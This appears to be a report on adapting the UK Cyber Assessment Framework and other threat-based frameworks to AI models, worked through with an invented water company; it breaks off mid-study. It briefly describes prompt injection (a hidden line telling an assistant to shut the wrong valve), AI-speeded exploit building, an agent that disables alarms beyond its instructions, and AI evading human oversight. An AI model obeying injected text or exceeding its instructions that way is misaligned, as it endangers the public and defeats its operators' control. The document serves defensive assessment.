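# Applying threat-based cyber assessment frameworks to general-purpose AI models

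## What these frameworks assess and where AI models enter

A cyber assessment framework is a published method for judging how well an organisation protects the computer systems behind a service that people depend on, such as drinking water, electricity or hospital care. The UK's version is the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. An assessor using such a framework decides which systems to assess, assumes attackers of a certain strength, and judges whether the defences are good enough. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into many different products. They make each of these steps harder because an organisation may run one inside its own systems, and its attackers may use one too.

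### The basic vocabulary

Marlbeck Water is an invented regional company that treats and pumps drinking water for half a million people. Its engineers run the pumps from a control room, and some log in from home through a remote-access gateway. The sector is a fair choice because the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026), a news release from November, of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years.

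A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the term to include weak procedures as well as faulty software. Marlbeck has a vulnerability if its gateway contains a programming error, and another if nobody closes the accounts of staff who leave.

NCSC (2018) defines an exploit as software or data that takes advantage of a vulnerability to cause unintended consequences. At Marlbeck, it might be a short program that sends the gateway a malformed login request and gets in without a password.

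Security staff call an attack a zero-day when it exploits a flaw that was unknown until then, and NIST defines *zero day attack* the same way. Marlbeck suffers one if intruders come through the gateway before its manufacturer knows about the flaw. Such attacks have been rare. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, more than 40,000 vulnerabilities were added to the public CVE catalogue in 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed about 400 as newly exploited that year, and about 40 as zero-days when attackers first used them. CISA can list only the exploitation it knows about, so the true numbers are presumably higher.

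A security control is a safeguard, such as Marlbeck's rule that a remote login needs a physical key as well as a password. A threat actor is a person, group or state that may attack, and is described by its aims, resources and skill. For Marlbeck, that could be a gang that wants a ransom or a foreign state that wants to be able to cut off the water in a crisis.

The system boundary determines what an assessment covers. NIST defines it as all the components that an official is to authorise for operation, excluding connected systems that are authorised separately. Marlbeck's assessors might include the control room, the gateway and the pumps but exclude the billing website, even though a cable connects it to the rest of the system.

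### What an assessment is for

Assessors use NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* to judge how far an organisation manages the cyber risks to its "essential functions", which for Marlbeck means supplying safe water. The company can carry out the assessment itself, or an outside body can do it, such as the regulator or a firm acting for the regulator. Marlbeck's managers use the result to learn what to fix, and the regulator uses it to decide whether the company is secure enough. The regulator also sets the required level of security, since NCSC has no regulatory powers.

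A good result means that Marlbeck's defences around particular systems should withstand attackers of a particular ability. Neither reader can take it as a promise that Marlbeck is safe. Unless a result specifies the attacker and the system, it gives a regulator very little information, so NCSC treats risk assessments that lack clearly defined threat assumptions as a sign of failure.

### Three approaches proposed in 2023

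The idea of adapting cybersecurity methods to AI predates the current models. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed three ways to do this in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They addressed developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which in October 2023 meant GPT-4. They thought GPT-4 was unlikely to have severe effects on national security.

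Under the functional approach, an organisation groups its security activities by purpose. At the time, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), and its AI Risk Management Framework had four (govern, map, measure, manage). Each function breaks down into outcomes. Marlbeck would check, for instance, that somebody would notice an intruder in the control-room network, whatever the intruder's method.

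The lifecycle approach follows a product from first plan to daily operation. Ee and colleagues divide a frontier model's lifecycle into six phases, from design and data collection through training, testing and staged release to monitoring. The aim is to deal with problems early, when they are easier to fix. For example, a developer who keeps dangerous material out of the training data has less need to train the finished model to withhold it, which is hard to do reliably.

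In a threat-based approach, defenders list the techniques that attackers use and check their protections against that list. The standard list in cybersecurity is ATT&CK, a public database that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's ATLAS is the equivalent for machine learning. Ee and colleagues found that ATLAS dealt mainly with attacks on models, which they called "effect on model". They wanted a companion catalogue of attacks that use models, which they called "effect on world", and advised its owners to consider restricting access so that attackers could not use it as a manual.

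Ee and colleagues called the approaches complementary because each has a gap that another fills. A list of known techniques is little help against a technique nobody has seen, whereas good governance, access control and monitoring help against both. But a company can have every function in place and still not know whether a determined attacker could get round them. A lifecycle plan tends to omit duties that run through every phase, such as guarding against insiders, and to neglect what outsiders do with the product after release. They also doubted that any single approach would be enough, because in AI, as in cybersecurity, systems change fast, new kinds of flaw keep appearing, and adversaries actively look for weak points. Wide use doesn't guarantee that a framework is helpful, either. In a 2020 survey they cite, 81% of 325 medium and large enterprises used ATT&CK, but only 57% of respondents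 found it helpful for locating gaps in their security tools.

The CAF combines two of these approaches. Its outcomes are much like a list of functions, and a regulator can set the target according to the strength of attack a company should withstand.

Some of what the 2023 proposal called for has since happened. In 2024, NIST published a generative-AI supplement to its AI framework and a new version of its Cybersecurity Framework with an added governance function. NIST had begun work on both before Ee and colleagues wrote, so the proposal may not have influenced either. Governments have also begun to test models directly, which is relevant to the "effect on world" side. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of such testing by the UK government in cyber security and other fields.

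### Four roles for a model in one assessment

The split between attacks on models and attacks with models is useful, but too coarse for an assessor at Marlbeck. GCSCC's *AI Cybersecurity*, from a cyber security research centre at Oxford, uses three categories, which are the security of AI, AI for security, and AI-enabled threats. That scheme suits the study of a whole country's readiness, but it is also too coarse for an assessor because it puts a stolen model and a misled model under one heading and has no separate heading for a model that does damage without any attacker. A model can have four roles in a single assessment.

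| Role of the model | Example at Marlbeck | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Asset to protect | A leak-prediction model that staff adapted using maps of the pipe network | Could someone steal it or tamper with it? |
| Component of the assessed system | An assistant that reads contractors' reports and drafts work orders | What happens to the water supply if the model makes a mistake or someone misleads it? |
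| Tool in an attacker's hands | A model with which a gang searches the gateway's software for flaws | Would the defences hold against attackers with this help? |
| Agent that does something unauthorised | A maintenance agent that, told to clear a backlog of alarms, switches the alarms off | What can it do beyond its instructions, and who would notice? |

A model is worth stealing mostly for its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief could also use Marlbeck's leak model to learn roughly where the pipes are weakest. Developers of large commercial models usually keep the weights themselves, and customers cannot check how well the developers guard them. Ee and colleagues list protection of weights against theft among the promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

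A model used as a component gives attackers another way into a system. In its assessment of the AI threat up to 2027, NCSC judged that the spread of AI through critical infrastructure "almost certainly" enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to get in. One way in is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a contractor's report could contain a line telling Marlbeck's assistant to order the wrong valve shut. According to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), NCSC has cautioned that developers may never fully eliminate this weakness. Programmers can counter older injection attacks on databases by enforcing a separation between data and instructions, but language models do not reliably keep the two apart.

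Attackers' use of AI matters even to a company that uses no AI itself. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites reports that frontier models can cut the time needed to find vulnerabilities and build exploits from months to hours. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity far more than it changes attackers' goals. Marlbeck's gang still wants a ransom, but it can try more ways to break in.

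An agent here is a model that takes actions, such as changing a setting or sending a command, with little supervision. Ee and colleagues counted autonomous AI systems as a subset of malicious actors. That category suits a model pursuing a hostile goal, but it fits Marlbeck's maintenance agent poorly. There was no intruder, the agent's login was valid, and the instruction that led to the damage was routine. An assessor who looks only for adversaries could miss this case.

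Answering one of these questions well doesn't answer the others. If Marlbeck encrypts its leak model and limits who can copy it, a contractor's report with a hidden instruction can still reach the assistant. Having an engineer approve every work order doesn't prevent the gang from using its own model to find the hole in the gateway. Faster patching closes that hole but doesn't affect the maintenance agent, which is already inside. Tight limits on the agent don't stop an employee from walking out with the leak model on a drive. One incident can also involve more than one role. If the gang's model writes the report that misleads Marlbeck's assistant, the assessor has two failures to look for.

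### The central problem

An assessor defines the attacker and the system, then judges the defences with both held fixed. The release of a new AI model can change both the attacker and the system.

Suppose assessors visit Marlbeck in March. They assume a criminal gang that can use published flaws but cannot find new ones, and they conclude that the defences are sufficient. In June a developer releases a model that finds new flaws and writes exploits for them. The gang gets access to it and can now do what the assessors assumed it could not. In the same week the supplier of Marlbeck's assistant switches it to the new model, which can use more of the software it connects to, so the system the assessors examined is no longer in use. Marlbeck's own staff have changed nothing, and the verdict in the March report is unchanged.

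National agencies described the attacker's side of this problem in 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) tells senior leaders that the threat to their organisations will change as the models improve. On 1 December, Britain's NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the British agency told organisations to reassess their cyber risk after two models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. Companies also cannot plan around a single product. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos belongs to a class of capability likely to spread, and points to similar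 work at OpenAI and at China's 360 Digital Security Group.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI had not created new ways to attack, and that the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find at scale. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being found. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* advises that effective security controls remain the best defence. So the controls that Marlbeck's assessors checked in March are still worth having in June. But the finding that they are enough is out of date, because it depended on what attackers could do at the time, and their abilities can grow well before the number of attacks does.

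The CAF partly addresses this. NCSC expects an organisation to carry out new risk assessments when it introduces a new technology or when the cyber threat changes. A company that replaces its gateway every few years can follow that rule. The rule is much harder to follow when the new technology arrives inside a supplier's update and the threat changes because a company Marlbeck has no dealings with launches a product.

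## Outcomes: how an assessment reaches its verdict

Whether Marlbeck's March verdict can outlast a new AI model depends partly on how the assessors reached it. An assessment under version 4.0 of the CAF produces 41 separate ratings rather than a score. For each rating, the assessor compares what the company does with a table of short statements.

### From four objectives to 41 ratings

NCSC's framework has four objectives, which together contain 14 principles. Each principle describes a broad result and is divided into contributing outcomes, which are narrow enough for an assessor to rate.

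| Objective | Principles | Contributing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | Governance; risk management; asset management; supply chain | 9 |
| B. Protecting against cyber attack | Protection policies and processes; identity and access control; data security; system security; resilient networks and systems; staff awareness and training | 20 |
| C. Detecting cyber security events | Security monitoring; threat hunting | 7 |
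| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | Response and recovery planning; lessons learned | 5 |

An outcome's code gives its place in this structure. For example, B4.d, vulnerability management, is the fourth outcome under the fourth principle of objective B.

Every contributing outcome has a table of indicators of good practice. The red column describes an organisation that has not achieved the outcome, and the green column describes one that has. Many tables also have an amber column for partial achievement, though some, such as the asset management table (A3.a), do not.

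An assessor should normally rate an outcome "achieved" only if every green statement is true, and "not achieved" if any red statement is true. For "partially achieved", every amber statement should be true and the organisation should be getting a real security benefit. NCSC rules out "giving credit for doing something vaguely relevant".

Suppose Marlbeck's administrators log in with a physical key and managers review what they do, but four engineers still share an administrator account on one old pump-control server. Shared administrator accounts are on the red list for privileged users (B2.c), so the rating is "not achieved", and good practice elsewhere in the table does not offset the shared account.

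The columns do not cover every case. If Marlbeck has a complete, current inventory of its equipment but has never ranked the items by importance, it misses a green indicator for asset management. No red indicator covers ranking, and that table has no amber column, so the assessor has to decide whether green or red fits better.

NCSC also lets an assessor treat a green indicator as not applicable if the organisation meets the objective in some other way, through a compensating measure. For the top rating on authentication (B2.a), for example, every user should need a second proof of identity as well as a password. Marlbeck has a pump controller too old to support that, so it keeps the controller off the network, in a locked room with a record of who enters. Government Security Group's *Introduction to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)*, guidance for UK government departments, requires evidence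 for any such alternative and requires reviewers to consider it. The exception is important for AI because the tables list few measures specific to AI models, so an operator will often have to rely on measures that aren't listed.

The regulator sets a target rating for each of the 41 outcomes, and nobody adds the ratings into a total. The set of targets, called a profile, can reflect an assumed strength of attack. Few organisations need the top rating for every outcome, which Government Security Group considers disproportionate for an ordinary government system.

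### How checklists and the NIST framework differ

Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that NCSC also backs, is much closer to a checklist. It prescribes technical controls in five areas, such as firewalls and malware protection, and an organisation passes by having them in place. For example, it must install fixes for serious software flaws within 14 days of their release. Two assessors should have no trouble agreeing whether Marlbeck met that deadline. But a company that takes 13 days meets it even if attackers need only two days to exploit the flaw.

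NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has more in common with the CAF because it is also a list of outcomes, now grouped under six functions, but it has no red and green columns. An organisation describes its current state and the state it wants to reach, then works to close the gap. The organisation can easily include AI in that description, but a regulator has no ready-made test for whether it has done enough.

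NCSC required the CAF to discourage box-ticking and to support meaningful target levels. These requirements are in tension, because a target is easiest to enforce when it leaves little room for argument. As a compromise, NCSC wrote specific indicators but lets assessors depart from them.

### What changed in version 4.0

NCSC released version 4.0 on 6 August 2025, the first update since April 2024. Computer Weekly's *NCSC updates CNI Cyber Assessment Framework* lists four changes: a new section on attackers' methods and motives, another on secure software, revised material on monitoring and threat hunting, and more coverage of AI-related risk throughout.

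Waller (2025), a consultant at the security company NCC Group, calls version 4.0 the most significant update to the CAF since it first appeared in 2018. *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* identifies three new contributing outcomes, which cover understanding threats (A2.b), secure software development and support (A4.b), and the use of threat intelligence and knowledge of normal behaviour in monitoring (C1.f). The total rose only from 39 to 41 because NCSC also consolidated the older material on hunting for hidden attackers.

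The most obvious place for an assessor to consider attackers' use of AI is the outcome on understanding threats. For the top rating, Marlbeck must work out the steps a "capable and well-resourced" attacker would take to reach the pumps, and justify what it does to obstruct each one. Under the risk-management outcome (A2.a), a company should also anticipate technological developments that someone could use against it. A company that ignored AI could hardly meet either indicator, though neither mentions it.

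Two indicators cover AI inside the assessed system, under the name "automated decision-making technologies". For the top rating on secure design (B4.a), an operator must "design and apply appropriate restrictions" so that these technologies cannot take actions that harm its systems. The top rating on secure configuration (B4.b) requires that the technologies' operation is "well understood, and decisions can be replicated". The indicator on restrictions is new, while the one on replication was already in NCSC's previous version.

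Both indicators appear only in the green column. If a regulator sets Marlbeck's target at "partially achieved" for secure design, the company can reach it without restricting its maintenance agent, provided the network is otherwise well designed. No red indicator in these two tables mentions a poorly understood model. An assessor could still object, but only on grounds outside the tables.

The wording on replication also fits some technologies better than others. A controller that opens a valve when pressure drops below a set level will do the same thing every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Marlbeck's assistant may draft two different work orders from the same contractor's report. If the supplier replaces the model, Marlbeck may have no way to run the old one again. On a strict reading, the assistant fails. Marlbeck might reply that the assistant decides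 nothing, because an engineer approves each order, or it might offer a complete log of inputs and outputs as a compensating measure. A log would help staff reconstruct a decision after an accident, but they still might not be able to reproduce it.

### Who requires an assessment

The CAF is guidance, and it gets its force from the regulators who adopt it. Operators of essential services use it to show they comply with the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, the UK's security rules for such services. According to Computer Weekly, nearly all UK bodies with powers to regulate cyber security now use the CAF. GovAssure, the scheme for assessing government systems, also uses it. Departments rate themselves, and an independent reviewer checks the result.

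Adoption of version 4.0 is uneven. Waller notes that each regulator sets its own timetable. Two operators could therefore face different questions about AI in the same year. Government Security Group described 39 outcomes in June 2025, before the new version came out.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025 (DSIT, 2025), would update the NIS Regulations and extend them to data centres and to managed service providers, which run computer systems for other organisations. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as less prescriptive than NIS2, the equivalent EU law, about the measures organisations must take. That leaves room for a framework based on outcomes.

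Ministers raised the possibility of AI provisions late in the Bill's passage. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how operators could identify and report near misses, and how to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that the work covered loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight. A week later the government tabled an amendment on learning from AI cyber security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

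The Bill is not yet law. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that a House of Lords committee believes the Bill fails to introduce the necessary security standards. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Bill's return to the Lords.

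As it stands, the Bill would require organisations to submit a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. Significant security breaches would qualify even if they had not yet disrupted a service. These reports could give regulators better evidence about attacks that use AI, but they would not in themselves change what an assessor has to find before rating an outcome as achieved.

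### The case for leaving the outcomes alone

There is a respectable argument that the CAF needs no changes for AI:

1. An outcome specifies what an organisation must achieve and leaves the method open.
2. A stronger attacker makes the result harder to achieve but does not change what the result is.
3. So AI does not require any new outcomes.

The argument fits the CAF's design, which Government Security Group calls "as future-proof as possible". It also fits the view of NCSC's chief executive that AI has not created new ways to attack. Marlbeck needs to keep attackers out of its control room's network whether a person or a model wrote their code.

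The outcomes themselves leave the method open, as claimed, but the indicators do so less. For the top rating on authentication, NCSC specifies multi-factor authentication and a review of the list of authorised users and systems at least every six months. Six months may be sensible when the list changes as staff come and go. If Marlbeck lets software agents create accounts for other agents, the list could be out of date within a day.

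NCSC says the indicators are not exhaustive, so an assessor can ask for more than they list. But if a company meets every green indicator, an assessor will need a good reason to refuse it the rating. In practice, the indicators therefore have more influence than their status as guidance suggests.

The claim about stronger attackers holds well for some outcomes. Marlbeck needs backups it can restore, whoever destroyed the originals. For other outcomes, though, NCSC specifies the kind of attacker in the rating criteria. Under the supply-chain outcome (A4.a), an amber rating requires suppliers to have security suited to "common threats", while a green rating requires critical suppliers to have security suited to capable and well-resourced attackers. If AI gives an ordinary gang the skills of a well-resourced one, a supplier that has changed nothing may no longer deserve amber.

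Someone who favours leaving the CAF alone can accept this, because the standard has risen with the threat, as NCSC presumably intended, without any change to the text. That works only if the assessor notices that "common" now means something more demanding. A harder problem arises when attackers become so fast that the usual method of achieving an outcome stops working.

### Vulnerability management as the hard case

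Outcome B4.d requires an organisation to manage "known vulnerabilities". For the top rating, it must track, prioritise and mitigate announced flaws in all its software "promptly", test its systems regularly, and have a third party check its understanding. For an amber rating, it must act promptly only on flaws that outsiders can reach, and it can rely on temporary mitigations for some internal flaws for an extended period. NCSC does not specify how many days "promptly" allows. The table is almost the same as in the previous version.

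Patching (installing a supplier's fix) protects a company only if it finishes before the attack arrives. Let *d* be the time from disclosure of a flaw to the first attack on Marlbeck, and *p* the time from disclosure to a working fix on Marlbeck's machines. If *p* is larger than *d*, Marlbeck is exposed for *p − d*.

If the supplier publishes a fix on the day of disclosure, and Marlbeck tests it for four days and waits six more for a night when it can safely take the gateway down, *p* is ten days. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. With that much time, Marlbeck would have finished 49 days early. If attackers need only 12 hours, Marlbeck is exposed for nine and a half days. Halving the time for testing and waiting still leaves it exposed for four and a half days.

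Incomplete figures for 2025 and 2026 show why this matters. About a tenth of the flaws that CISA listed as newly exploited in 2025 were zero-days, so *d* was below zero for the first victims and faster patching could not have protected them. For the rest, *d* could shrink sharply because the time needed to build an exploit has reportedly fallen to hours.

The figures make it unsafe to assume a gap of weeks, but they do not establish that the typical gap has shrunk to hours. Building an exploit is only part of *d*, because attackers also have to choose a target and reach it. The figures also do not show how the delays were distributed among the other nine-tenths of CISA's cases, which a regulator would want to know before replacing "promptly" with a deadline.

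Releasing a fix can even help attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see what the supplier changed and work out where the flaw was. If a model does that comparison quickly, attackers will probably be able to exploit the flaw before a water company with a ten-day process can install the fix.

Marlbeck could respond by skipping the tests, but one red indicator under the outcome on secure software (A4.b) is that software, including updates and patches, "undergoes little to no testing". It is unclear from the wording whether the supplier or the operator should do the testing. Either way, a bad update to a control system can interrupt the water supply even without an attacker. Below some value of *d*, Marlbeck needs a different measure, such as disconnecting the gateway until the fix is ready. NCSC uses the word "mitigated" and gives patching as an example,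 so disconnection could satisfy B4.d. Engineers who normally work from home would then have to drive to the site.

The amber rating also looks weaker. Leaving internal flaws open for a long time is tolerable if an intruder who gets past the gateway would struggle to exploit them, but with a model's help the intruder may need much less time and skill to do so.

The word "known" also excludes much of what AI models find. Narayan told Parliament that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, or about two and a half per repository. A defender who can search code this easily has less excuse for waiting until somebody else announces a flaw, and an assessor could reasonably expect more from the regular testing that B4.d already requires. Marlbeck would still have difficulty searching its gateway, because the manufacturer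 may not share the source code.

### Does AI require new outcomes?

The best defence of the existing list is that other outcomes provide protection when patching fails. Under the outcome on secure design, exploiting any single vulnerability should not affect the essential function. The top rating on preparing for disruption (B5.a) requires a company to respond to heightened risk with immediate, if temporary, security measures, and the top rating on response plans (D1.a) requires it to plan for attacks that nobody has seen before. If Marlbeck does all this well, people will still have water even if an intruder gets through the gateway.

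This reply is largely convincing as a defence of the list, but less so as a defence of the tables. The green indicators for secure design cover things that should help, such as separate network zones, simple data flows and easy recovery, but none directly tests whether the water supply would survive if an attacker exploited a single flaw. An assessor could confirm them all without asking what would happen if someone took over the gateway. Withstanding a single vulnerability is also a less demanding standard than it used to be, because an attacker who can easily find one flaw can look for a second to use with it.

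The relative importance of the outcomes also changes. When attackers were slow, a company that patched quickly could tolerate a poorly divided network, because few intruders would get far enough to benefit from it. Against fast attackers, the company depends more on those divisions. A regulator could respond by raising the target for secure design from amber to green, without adding any outcomes to the list.

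AI agents that exceed their instructions are a harder test for the CAF, because most of objective B concerns attacks. Marlbeck's maintenance agent switched off the alarms without any attacker. The CAF's indicator on restricting automated decisions would cover this, and so would one on monitoring (C1.a), under which a company should promptly detect "undesirable user and system behaviour". But both indicators are in green columns, so a company with amber targets could miss them. The government's interest in adding loss of control to the wider regime suggests that ministers do not think the present arrangements are enough.

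The list of outcomes can change, as it did in version 4.0, when NCSC added three because it judged that the threat had changed. None of the three is specific to AI, and all would be useful against an attacker who had never used a model, so the case for new indicators is stronger than the case for new outcomes. NCSC allows sector-specific additions, so operators and regulators can add either.

### The assessor's judgement

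NCSC describes the rating of outcomes as "primarily a matter of expert judgement", and the CAF can accommodate AI largely because of this. An assessor who has read the 2026 warnings can decide that "promptly" now means hours for a gateway on the open internet but still means weeks for an isolated pump controller. By contrast, the 14-day rule in Cyber Essentials is fixed until someone revises it.

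The same freedom lets two competent assessors disagree. One may rate Marlbeck's ten-day process green because it beats the Cyber Essentials deadline, while another rates it red because attackers may need only hours. Both have followed NCSC's instructions, and Marlbeck's result depends on which one does the assessment. Government Security Group adopted the CAF partly so that government could compare its resilience with that of other essential services, and such comparisons are of little use if assessors apply different standards.

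Regulators can differ in the same way. According to ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*, the Bill would give the Technology Secretary an oversight role meant to make 12 regulators more consistent, and a code of practice would provide guidance. These measures might reduce differences between regulators, but would do less to reduce those between two assessors at the same regulator.

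AI probably widens these differences. NCSC expects assessors to have cyber security expertise and sector knowledge, which they build up over years of seeing how attacks unfold. An assessor who knows water companies well may have little idea what a model released last month can do. A regulator could find out how serious the problem is by giving several assessors the same evidence about one company and comparing their ratings.

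Assessors could also write down the assumptions behind each rating. If a report uses only the word "promptly", Marlbeck's regulator has nothing to check when a new model comes out. If the assessor explains in the March report why they took "promptly" to mean 48 hours for internet-facing systems, the regulator can ask in June whether 48 hours is still short enough.

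## Threat actors: setting a target level when attackers use AI

To judge whether 48 hours is still short enough, Marlbeck's regulator needs to know which attackers the assessor had in mind. The regulator has usually done much of the choosing itself, because the targets in a CAF profile include an assumption about the attacker.

### How an assumed attacker becomes a target

The NCSC allows a regulator to set a profile by the attacks an organisation should resist, such as attacks of basic or moderate capability. Marlbeck's managers see only the resulting ratings. If their target for secure design is amber, they can't tell which attacker the regulator expected an organisation rated amber to stop.

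More of the reasoning behind GovAssure, the scheme for government systems, is public. Government Security Group's *Government Cyber Security Policy Handbook* describes two profiles. Baseline, the minimum for every government organisation, covers attackers of average or lower capability and mainly untargeted attacks, which hit anyone with the weakness they exploit. Enhanced adds indicators for more persistent and capable attackers. A department may need it for a system that supports critical infrastructure or holds especially important data.

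Both profiles are based on ATT&CK, MITRE's database of attackers' methods. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an intrusion, such as getting in or moving to another machine. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as guessing passwords. The database also has pages for more than 140 known groups, each listing the techniques analysts have seen the group use.

According to Government Security Group, the designers modelled the likeliest damaging attacks on government in ATT&CK and chose the CAF indicators that would mitigate them. For Marlbeck, a regulator might do it like this:

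1. It picks a likely attack, in which a gang locks the control room's computers and demands a ransom.
2. It writes the attack as a chain of techniques. The gang tricks an engineer into giving away a password, logs in through the gateway, crosses from the office network to the control room, and encrypts the machines.
3. It looks for indicators that would break the chain. A second proof of identity blocks the login, separate network zones block the crossing, and tested backups limit the damage.
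4. It sets the target ratings high enough that Marlbeck has to meet those indicators.

AI can undermine step 1 by making a different attack likely, and step 3 by letting attackers get past a measure that used to stop them. ATT&CK might not change in either case, because it records what attackers do but contains little about how fast they do it or what it costs them. Phishing, for example, is the same technique whether a gang sends 50 clumsy messages or 50,000 well-researched ones. A regulator could therefore check its modelling against the latest version of ATT&CK, find no technique missing, and keep a profile that has become too weak.

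AI could undermine Baseline's focus on untargeted attacks in a similar way. Tailoring an attack to one company used to take a person hours, so criminals did it only for promising victims. If a model can read Marlbeck's website and write to each engineer about their own pumping station, a gang can tailor its attack to every water company in the country. Marlbeck would then face attacks that look targeted, even though the criminals have no particular interest in it.

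Government Security Group acknowledges that the profiles have limits. An organisation that meets the Baseline profile may detect an attack late, or hear about a sophisticated one only from a third party. For the Enhanced profile, the Group does not assume that a system handling OFFICIAL information, the lowest of the UK's three security classifications, "can or should be entirely impenetrable to an advanced state adversary".

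That exclusion is sensible, since stopping a determined state would cost far more than most systems are worth. But its effect depends on how many attackers have the skills of an advanced state. If a criminal gang acquires some of those skills, it could breach a department that fully meets the Enhanced profile. Outsiders would struggle to tell how close that is to happening, because only people with a login to the government's security website can read the two profiles.

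### RAND's five attacker classes

Developers of AI models have a more explicit scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, defines five classes of attack by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). It pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop most attacks of that class. The report is about preventing the theft of a model's weights, but the classes would suit other targets.

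| Class | RAND's label | Resources for one operation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person for several days, with up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 and their own attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals for several months, with up to $1 million and major infrastructure; the class also includes insiders | SL3 |
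| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills for a year, with up to $10 million and a state's resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion and infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

RAND makes weaker claims about the higher security levels. It says a system at SL3 can "likely" thwart a crime syndicate, but only that one could plausibly say a system at SL5 would thwart most top-priority state operations.

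RAND's definitions of the OC classes fit AI-assisted attackers better than the class labels do. Suppose an OC3 operation takes ten professionals four months, or 40 person-months. If a model does nine-tenths of the work, one person can do the rest in the same four months. RAND defines each class as operations roughly as capable as those of a team of the stated size, so this lone attacker belongs in OC3, even though the label's reference to syndicates makes OC2 seem a better fit. An operator that chose SL2 because it expected only individual attackers would therefore have set its target too low.

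### Does identity predict ability?

The CAF's "basic capability", GovAssure's "advanced state adversary" and RAND's labels all rely to some degree on the assumption that you can roughly infer what an attacker can do from who they are. NCSC made this link explicit in a January 2024 assessment of AI and the cyber threat. It included a table that sorted attackers into three classes, from highly capable states down to novices, and listed each class's intent, level of capability and expected gain from AI.

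The premise was reasonable because serious attacks were expensive. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* puts the market price of an exploit for an unknown browser flaw at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. Specialists often needed months or years to find such a flaw and write a working exploit for it. A security team that saw such an exploit in use could fairly assume that the attacker had a government's budget or close to it.

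By May 2025, NCSC expected AI tools to give a wider range of state and non-state attackers the ability to break into systems, though it expected some differences between attackers to remain. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, NCSC thought only highly capable states could build their own models for attack, while everyone else would use off-the-shelf models. This difference matters less as off-the-shelf models improve.

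NCSC's current view dates from November 2026, when it published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the threat to 2028. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports the review's prediction that it is "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80 to 90%. NCSC also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then.

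Ransomware is mostly a criminal business, so NCSC expects criminals as well as states to have useful AI tools within two years, though it does not expect the two to become equal. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes Horne, NCSC's chief executive, as saying that China is the country best positioned to use AI against British infrastructure.

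The review also contains evidence that, even without AI, an attacker's identity was a poor guide to its methods. It found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service. State-linked hackers often used these methods too. Martin reports that they frequently exploited flaws that already had a fix but that the victim had not patched in time. So if Marlbeck knows that an attacker works for a state, it can estimate the most that the attacker could do, but the actual attack may be one that any competent gang could carry out.

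### Five state groups, one model

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave one AI model the identities of five attacker groups and compared the results, which should differ if identity determines ability. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that usually works for a state. The five were three Russian groups (APT28, APT29 and APT44), one Chinese group (APT41) and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The researchers wrote the instructions for each identity from the group's public page in ATT&CK.

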